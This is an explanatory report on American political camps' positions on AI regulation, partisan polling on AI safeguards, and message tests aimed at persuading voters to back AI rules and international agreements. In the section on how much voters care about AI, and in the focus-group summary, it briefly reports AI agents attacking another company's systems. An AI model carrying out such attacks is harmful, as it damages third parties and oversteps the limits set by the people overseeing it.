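# Cross-party support for AI regulation, and how populist voters are persuaded to back international AI agreements

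## The political camps and what they are asked to support

Since 2025 Americans have argued over whether government should limit artificial intelligence (AI), and the disagreement does not follow party lines. Part of Donald Trump's base and many left-wing Democrats want hard limits on the companies that build the most advanced systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump and the technology investors allied with him want development to go fast. American law does not bind companies in China, so people who want AI slowed or made safer everywhere usually propose agreements with other governments. But nationalist voters who dislike the technology companies often dislike foreign commitments as well.

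### The camps on the right

Most of the variety among the political camps is within Trump's coalition. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) cites Tim Estes, who founded a company that aims to make the internet safer for children. Estes told her that populists, pro-family conservatives and national-security conservatives had allied against the "tech accelerationist crowd", and that together they made up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. The percentage is an advocate's guess, but other accounts describe a similar division.

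Political scientists commonly define populism as a view of politics that sets decent ordinary people against a corrupt elite. It can be left-wing or right-wing. For the populist right, whose core supporters are often called the MAGA base (from "Make America Great Again"), the elite now includes the heads of the AI companies. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*, calls them "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. He accuses them of building a "techno-feudalism" in which average Americans become "digital serfs". Marjorie Taylor Greene, until late 2025 one of Trump's most loyal allies in Congress, warned of mass unemployment in the working class. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacks what he calls transhumanism, the technology elite's supposed ambition to enhance human bodies and minds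 with AI. The camp's arguments cover jobs, children and the soul, and hostility to the people in charge of the technology is common to all of them.

Religious and pro-family conservatives share much of that language but often ask for less. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Mitchell that the dispute was about values, because a person who thinks human nature is material and programmable will see human flourishing differently from one who believes in a soul. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted the White House to set up an AI council where religious Americans would have a voice. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, supports experiments with AI in general but opposes "beta testing on our children", as Mint reported. A good child-safety law might satisfy her, but it would not satisfy Bannon, who wants AI "stopped, slowed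 down" and put under human control.

Hausenloy (2025), writing in the British magazine UnHerd, described national-security hawks as sharing the belief that China must not be first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They disagree about how to prevent it. Some would remove every obstacle facing American companies, while others would hold China back, for instance by denying it advanced chips. Hausenloy explained the split by arguing that the more officials fear losing control of AI itself, the more they favor obstruction, since winning a race to build an uncontrollable system would not be a victory. Hawley is also a national-security hawk. He has proposed a ban on trade in AI technology with China, and hawks like him clashed with the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips. In diplomacy, hawks who want only speed will see any joint limit as a concession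 to China, but those who also fear the technology have at least one reason to want China bound by the same rules.

The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want light regulation. Its best-known figures are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen's firm backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million. Andreessen calls the idea of AI killing humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, and he expects productivity growth to take care of jobs. Accelerationists point to nuclear power, which they think excessive regulation crippled. One industry lobbyist told Mint that existing state laws on fraud, consumer rights and child safety already cover the abuses,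 and that fifty contradictory sets of AI rules would hold back American firms. The camp also cites competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz said on his podcast that if killer robots were coming, he preferred American ones. Hausenloy doubts that the China argument is always sincere, because Nvidia lobbied against the export controls that hawks wanted.

Not everyone in the AI industry belongs to the tech right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for leading firms to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

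Libertarians are a small group, and Estes counted them alongside the technology lobby. They worry mainly about state power. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine new AI models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, welcomed that it was voluntary but objected to the discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency. He said a government could "weaponize" such power against a company it disliked (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Libertarians' suspicion of the state also makes them possible partners for the left on surveillance.

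### The camps on the left

Progressives distrust AI companies because they concentrate power in private hands. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to close loopholes that let data brokers gather information on Americans through corporations, and he is looking to libertarian Republicans for help, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. Progressives and rural conservatives also share local complaints about how data centers, the vast buildings full of chips that run AI, affect land and electricity bills.

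Centrist Democrats are more careful. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on data centers, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted a three-year pause and kept campaigning for a stronger law. Zoe Lofgren, a senior House Democrat from California, talks about responsible rules "while also fostering innovation".

Unions treat AI as a workplace issue. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the studios' use of AI, and the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have pressed states to require a human in the cab of self-driving trucks. Their concern about jobs overlaps with Bannon's, but unions seek protection through contracts and labour law, which much of the right has long resisted.

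### The administration and the new Congress

Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them (preemption). He has since adopted some safety measures, all voluntary. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on government vetting of new models because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Less than two weeks later he signed a version that gives officials up to 30 days to examine an advanced system before release, if the developer agrees, as O'Brien reported.

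On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on "self-policing". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that he then created a task force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according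 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The task force's name uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. Another order of September 29, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in agencies' communications, but it doesn't change the legal definition of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. So when Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", he was praising AI in general, not answering the people who want to ban superintelligence in the older sense. Pollsters who use the word now have to account for both meanings.

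Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a later client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gave them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. From January 2027 they can hold hearings and compel testimony, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on that count they need five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives would have to join them if every member voted. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Anyone drafting a bill therefore has to consider whether the populist right's anger at AI companies will turn into Republican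 votes.

### From testing to a ban, and from a hotline to a treaty

The mildest domestic proposals would make companies disclose more. House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Stricter proposals would regulate testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, whom National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* names as the likely future chair of the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. The September accord also provides for auditors, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

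Liability rules let a company choose its precautions but make it pay if they fail. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would let people sue a developer when its system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do. Hawley has introduced his own liability bill. Licensing goes further than liability. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's, and other Democrats have suggested federal charters like those banks hold.

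The most restrictive proposal is to halt development. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote the day after the election that her party's first task should be a pause on advanced AI development and "a ban on artificial superintelligence"; Casar reposted her message with the word "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

Commitments to other countries vary as widely, and a voter who accepts one may reject the next:

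- A hotline or incident channel lets officials warn each other in a crisis. It limits nobody's technology. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963.
- A political declaration states common aims and has no legal force. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023.
- A specific mutual pledge rules out one use. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
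- A binding treaty creates legal duties, though it may give nobody the means to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.
- A verified treaty adds the checking. For AI this would probably mean counting advanced chips and monitoring data centers, on American soil as well as Chinese.

The last item, a treaty, requires nationalist voters to accept the most. It allows foreign inspections and restricts American companies, and it works only if the other side cannot cheat undetected. It also needs the largest majority at home, because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty.

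### Three meanings of agreement

News reports often describe left and right as "united" on AI. The word can mean three very different things: that people in both parties give pollsters the same answer, that opposed camps have joined to stop something, or that they have joined to pass something.

National Law Review cites an October 2026 survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. A parent worried about chatbots, a homeowner with a rising electricity bill and someone who fears human extinction could all have given that answer for different reasons. Analysts often also report the partisan gap, the percentage-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. In an NBC News exit poll that MeriTalk cites, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote,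 a gap of 26 points. A small gap shows that the parties' voters answer a question similarly, but not that they would work together.

A cross-party coalition exists only when people or groups from opposed camps act together on an issue. The easier kind to form is a blocking coalition, whose members agree only on what to stop. When the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, a defender of states' rights and a critic of corporate power could vote the same way for unrelated reasons.

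To pass a law, people have to agree on who tests the models, what the penalties are, and whether state laws survive. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has proposed a "Trump America AI Act", which Estes thought could unite the whole Trump coalition apart from its big technology donors. But her bill would create a single federal rulebook, and Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum on which states can build. The single rulebook might hold the right together but could lose the votes the bill needs from the left. Some legislators do work across party lines, as Hawley does on AI bills with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, but a jointly introduced bill still needs much more support to become law.

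Frames and elite cues might both change opinion. A frame is the consideration that a message puts first. For example, a message can present the same audit requirement as protection for children, for jobs or against Chinese spies. An elite cue is a signal from a leader, party or trusted figure that people use to form an opinion on something they know little about. People are likely to rely on such cues about AI because it is technical and new, and because Republican voters hear Trump and Bannon say opposite things about it.

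### What each kind of evidence can show

With a good sample, pollsters can estimate how many Republicans agree with a statement about AI. But agreeing commits respondents to nothing, and the result can shift with the question's wording or with what it leaves out. For example, someone who favours a treaty in the abstract may change their mind after hearing an opponent call it surrender to Beijing.

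Experiments give stronger evidence about causes. If researchers show a message from Trump to randomly chosen people and no message to others, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the message. But the setting is artificial. Participants read one short text with full attention, see no counterargument, and usually answer within minutes. A five-point effect might fade within a week or disappear once a rival campaign responds.

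Votes, bills, protests and campaign spending are evidence of behaviour, often behaviour that involved some sacrifice, but they lack a comparison group. A Republican senator who votes to protect state AI laws may be responding to parents, a governor or a donor, or acting on conviction, and the roll call does not show which.

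## What polls show about support for AI regulation in each party

In most polls since 2025, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats have said that the government should do more to regulate AI. The gap between the parties depends mainly on the question. Democrats are 20 to 30 points more likely than Republicans to say the government hasn't done enough, but the parties usually answer within about six points of each other when asked about a particular safeguard, such as a safety test before release. General worry about AI used to be more common among Republicans, but by 2026 it was more common among Democrats.

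### Concern about AI in general

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan pollster, has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Pew recruited the 5,023 respondents by randomly sampling home addresses. Like several other pollsters, it counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

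After that tie, Democrats became more worried about AI than Republicans. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), shows the share in each party who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
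| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

Pew repeated the question, so its results are the best evidence that a partisan gap is opening in the direction one would expect under a president who favors fast AI development. The seven-point gap is still small by the standards of American politics. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned barely changed, going from 9 to 10 percent, while the share who felt both equally rose from 31 to 40 percent.

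Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent between 2023 and 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Views in the rest of each party did not change significantly. Strong partisans tend to follow politics closely, so we would expect roughly this pattern if people were taking their views on AI from their own side. But Trump's return to office can't explain all of the change, because the Republican figure had already dropped four points by 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

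Nearly all the change in views about AI and jobs was among Democrats. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats did. Republicans who warn of mass unemployment therefore still have an audience in their own party.

### Whether the government has done enough

Between March 19 and 23, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". In its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats said it was not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults a similar question in February and March, but offered three answers: too little, too much and about the right amount. In its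 report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats chose "too little". Both figures are lower than Quinnipiac's, probably in part because people who were only mildly dissatisfied could choose the middle answer.

In two polls from October 2026, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13. In that survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters in Georgia for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In that poll, 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to do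 more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves (*AJC poll*, 2026).

A narrow majority of Republicans support more AI regulation, and most of the rest are content with things as they are. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38 percent of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount to regulate AI, and only 7 percent said it had done too much. Few Republicans, then, want the deregulation that much of the tech right favors.

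Some of those contented Republicans may be expressing approval of Trump more than a view about AI. A separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults, also reported by Anderson and Bishop, found that in March 2025, two months into his term, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) shows the same tendency. In January 2026, 57 percent of MAGA supporters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 36 percent of all registered voters. Fox's overall figure has barely changed since 2023. That could mean that few people changed their minds, or that Republicans gained confidence and Democrats lost it when the presidency changed hands.

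In the survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 24 points on the question that named no politician. Naming two rival candidates will split the parties on almost anything, so the better comparison is with other issues. AI regulation had the smallest gap of all the issues tested, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger, at 75 or 76.

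### Whether the parties are moving apart on regulation

Annenberg repeated its regulation question in June and July 2026 with 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also answered in the spring. The share who said "too little" rose from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans and from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 22. Each party's figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so neither the increases nor the narrowing is certain, but there is no sign that the gap is widening.

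The same respondents changed their views on data centers much more. In about four months, opposition to building one locally rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. The overall rise of 12 points is far more than chance would produce. Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats, even though Trump was urging them in the opposite direction.

Polls that ask different questions can't show whether the gap between the parties has grown. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported on an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 54 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats said the government should strictly regulate AI, a gap of 12 points. Quinnipiac's gap in March 2026 was 29 points, but its question was about what the government has done, not what it should do.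 A Republican who trusts Trump can want strict rules and also think he is already providing them. Quinnipiac also asked its own question in April 2025, when 69 percent of all adults said the government was not doing enough, and that share rose modestly to 74 percent a year later.

The same caution applies to the extinction figures. In the Amherst poll, 53 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the October 2026 poll by ABC and its partners, 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The gap is more than twice as large in the second poll, but its question also asked about a stronger claim. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico, in which 17 percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters said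 AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, presented this as near-agreement. But the groups differed on the next answer down the scale, with 17 percent of Trump voters and 26 percent of Harris voters calling the risk significant. Pausing AI development had the support of 44 percent of Trump voters and 58 percent of Harris voters.

Academic researchers disagree about whether attitudes to AI are starting to divide along party lines. Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in support for strict regulation, but party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. They described the parties as "of one mind", which overstates the result, because ideology is so closely tied to party in the United States that controlling for it removes much of the difference between the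 two parties' supporters. Their analysis does suggest that in early 2025 party itself added little to what a person's broader politics would predict.

In *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues came closer to finding a divide. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, they surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, they found four types of belief. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred education and retraining. These groups lined up with existing political preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit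 the division.

They surveyed people only once, so they could show that a division existed but not that it was growing. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) compared their results with their own 2022 survey and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. Pew's yearly series is more informative about change than any of these. It shows the parties' supporters starting to divide in how they feel about AI. Annenberg's two surveys show no such division so far in whether people want more regulation, but they were only a few months apart, so they can rule out only a fast change.

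### Support for particular safeguards

The parties agree much more about specific proposals. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polls people on policies taken mostly from bills in Congress. In its *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 79 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats nationally favored a new federal agency to oversee AI. Almost as many wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before making decisions about things like insurance claims, loans or hiring.

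The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported even closer agreement from a survey of 1,007 likely voters. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72 percent in each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release, and more than 80 percent in each wanted a guaranteed off switch. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, and 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats chose the public interest (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

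| Question | Source and date of poll | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 59 | 88 | 29 |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 54 | 80 | 26 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58 | 80 | 22 |
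| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Create a federal agency for AI | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 79 | 85 | 6 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 77 | 83 | 6 |
| Government test for AI that makes critical decisions | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 78 | 82 | 4 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Cawley, June 2026 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

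Sponsorship doesn't fully explain the small gaps at the bottom of the table, since a university program and Fox News got results close to the advocacy group's. A more likely reason is that Republicans can support a safety test without criticizing Trump, which is harder when they are asked whether his government has done enough. Most of these questions also mention no cost, which helps keep the gaps small. And when nearly 80 percent of all respondents approve of something, the parties have little room to differ.

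In an earlier survey, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic proposals they were asked about. This is better evidence of settled support than a yes or no given without hearing the arguments, though a respondent reading balanced arguments at home is under much less pressure than a voter in the middle of a campaign.

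### What Trump's voters want

The most detailed evidence about Republicans comes from a survey commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards and so has an interest in the results. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 750 Republican voters between May 8 and 10, 2026, with a margin of error of four points. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to delay a system that national-security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat.

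Respondents were also asked to choose between quotations from two Trump officials. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, had said "We’ve got to let the private sector cook". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the administration would "make sure that things stay safe". Seventy-one percent said Bessent's words were closer to their beliefs, 12 percent chose Sacks's, and 17 percent were not sure. Because both men had worked for Trump, Republicans could not choose on party loyalty alone. But the quotations are badly matched. Few people would say they were against things staying safe, and agreeing with Bessent does not mean supporting a law. The item on testing gives stronger evidence, because respondents could choose the voluntary approach that Trump later adopted, and only about one in six did.

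In the same month, Politico's *Poll* found that 13 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of AI and let the market decide. That is very close to the 12 percent in ARI's survey who wanted no testing standards, although the two polls had different sponsors and questions. Only about one in eight Trump voters seems to hold the pure free-market position.

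Support for regulation among Trump voters is harder to measure. About three quarters told Politico they wanted either strict regulations or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves, but those are very different policies. The broad principles resemble the voluntary accord Trump signed in September, and someone who supports them might oppose most of the bills that Democrats want to pass. Trump voters were also evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, at 42 percent each.

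In polls, MAGA voters are generally less worried about AI than other Republicans. In the Politico poll, 42 percent of Trump voters who identified as MAGA expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 51 percent of other Trump voters. Fox News (2026) found in April that 57 percent of MAGA Republicans viewed AI favorably, slightly more than the 53 percent of all Republicans who did. In October, 80 percent of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while other Republicans were divided, 49 to 50 percent, according to The Pulse of NH.

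This seems inconsistent with Steve Bannon's attacks on the AI companies. The explanation may be that "MAGA" in a poll mostly identifies people attached to Trump, only some of whom share Bannon's hostility to the technology elite. About six in ten Republicans in the ABC poll are MAGA Republicans. The polls do not separate Bannon's kind of populist from the rest, so they do not show how many Republicans would side with him against the president. They do indicate that the Republicans most open to criticism of Trump's AI policy are often outside the MAGA base.

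### How wording changes the result

On one ARI item, 82 percent of Republicans agreed that "Big Tech companies developing powerful AI systems should not be allowed to police themselves". Two months earlier, when Quinnipiac asked a neutral question, whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 59 percent of Republicans said no. Either figure could appear in a headline as Republican support for AI regulation, despite the 23-point gap between them.

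Several features of ARI's item would push the number up. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. "Big Tech" names an industry that many Republicans already resent, and "police themselves" suggests wrongdoing. The item does not mention government, so respondents who dislike federal agencies have nothing to object to. The Georgia poll used plainer language for the same basic contrast between government regulation and self-regulation by companies, and 61 percent of Republicans favored government regulation. Georgia's likely voters may differ from Republicans nationally, but that result is much closer to Quinnipiac's than to ARI's.

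The order of questions may also have mattered. The first question in the ARI survey was about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. In the next two, respondents read that Trump was considering government tests of advanced systems and that, on Fox News, he had called for safeguards. If Morning Consult asked the questions in the printed order, Republicans had read twice that Trump favored precautions before they were asked whether testing should be mandatory. The 71 percent figure may therefore reflect what Republicans would think if Trump supported such a law.

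The two questions measure different things, so the results don't show that the true figure is 59 percent and that ARI added 23 points. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

Competition with China is the drawback of AI regulation that polls most often leave out. In December 2025, Fox asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities in every group (Balara, 2025). In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Safety was chosen by 73 percent and staying ahead by 23 percent (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In both polls, people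 could choose safety without accepting that China would get ahead.

Politico's pollsters asked Trump voters whether they would put safety first even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split 42 to 42 percent, while 54 percent of other Trump voters still chose safety. The samples are too different to say how much of the drop comes from the wording. But opponents of regulation will certainly talk about China in any campaign, so the Politico figures are probably a better guide to how Republican support would hold up.

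### Importance, strength of feeling and trust

For most of 2026, AI did not decide how people voted. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue.

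Jain's result is compatible with Fox's May poll, in which 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Fox asked about AI by itself, while Jain's respondents had to rank it against everything else. Attention has also grown since both polls, which came before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company's systems in July. By late September, 69 percent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The November exit poll, which asked about AI and data centers together, suggests that the issue mattered to more voters by then, but its question was too different from Jain's to measure the growth.

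Democrats generally feel more strongly about AI than Republicans do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. The gap widened to 21 points for those who were "very concerned", with 28 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats. In Annenberg's summer poll, 36 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats strongly opposed local data centers. Democratic politicians therefore have more reason than Republican ones to expect their voters to punish them over AI.

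Democrats and Republicans also differ in what they fear from AI. In the ABC poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs. Sixty-six percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC also found limited agreement between the parties in a poll taken as the midterms approached. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with other countries, and less about the environment.

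People who support regulation in the abstract also disagree about who should do it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 37 percent were not sure. Among Trump voters in the Politico poll, 59 percent preferred federal rules and 24 percent state rules. These answers don't show support for preemption, because someone who would like Congress to set the rules may still want state laws to apply until it does. Neither pollster asked whether state laws should apply in the meantime.

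In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 percent trusted Democrats more and 19 percent trusted Republicans more. About half had also trusted neither party in April, so the summer's incidents did not shift many people toward either one. The Washington Times (2026) reported similar distrust in an NBC News poll from the spring. The Associated Press and NORC found that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

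But when Fox asked in April which party would do a better job on AI, 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats, 46 percent chose the Republicans, and almost no one chose neither. Among Republicans, 84 percent chose their own party. Voters usually face much the same choice in a general election, so a Republican who distrusts both parties on AI may well keep voting for Republicans who oppose regulating it.

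## Tests of which messages about AI risk persuade which voters

Since 2025, several organizations have published tests of whether campaigners for AI regulation should talk to American voters first about jobs, children, cyberattacks, the power of technology companies or human extinction. Jobs and children did well in every test that included them, and the results available by party show support from both Republicans and Democrats. Extinction did badly when tested against everyday concerns. But in one set of focus groups, conservatives took catastrophic risks more seriously after hearing about an attack that AI agents had already carried out.

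Most of the organizations campaign on AI or advise people who do, and only some published results by party. Their findings differ partly because they measured different things.

### Liking a message and being changed by it

In the simplest message tests, researchers ask people how convincing a statement is, or which of several statements they prefer. The answers don't reliably show whether a statement changed anyone's opinion. A mother who already wants chatbots kept away from children will probably call a message on that subject convincing, even though it hasn't changed her opinion. Someone else may dislike a message about cyberattacks and still come away slightly more worried.

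Measuring how much a message changes voters' opinions requires a randomized experiment with a comparison group that doesn't see the message. The results can easily rank messages differently than voters' ratings do. Large majorities in both parties already support safety tests for AI, so a popular message about safety tests has few people left to persuade, while a less popular message on an unfamiliar subject may have more.

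Ratings are still useful to a campaign because people outside a survey don't have to finish reading, and a message they find dull or ridiculous may never get enough attention to persuade them.

Focus groups are better for finding out why people react as they do. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see at which sentence they turned their dials down and ask why. But a focus group is small, its members are not a random sample, and they hear each other's opinions. If six out of eight conservative men like a sentence, that doesn't mean 75 percent of conservative men would, so a larger survey has to establish how common the reaction is.

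### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues present the main evidence against leading with extinction. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want the public to press for rules that reduce the danger, but they argue that campaigners should talk about other things.

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online, weighting the sample by demographics and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message highly. Respondents saw each message three or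 four times on average, so the researchers could estimate how much more compelling one message was than another, as well as rank them.

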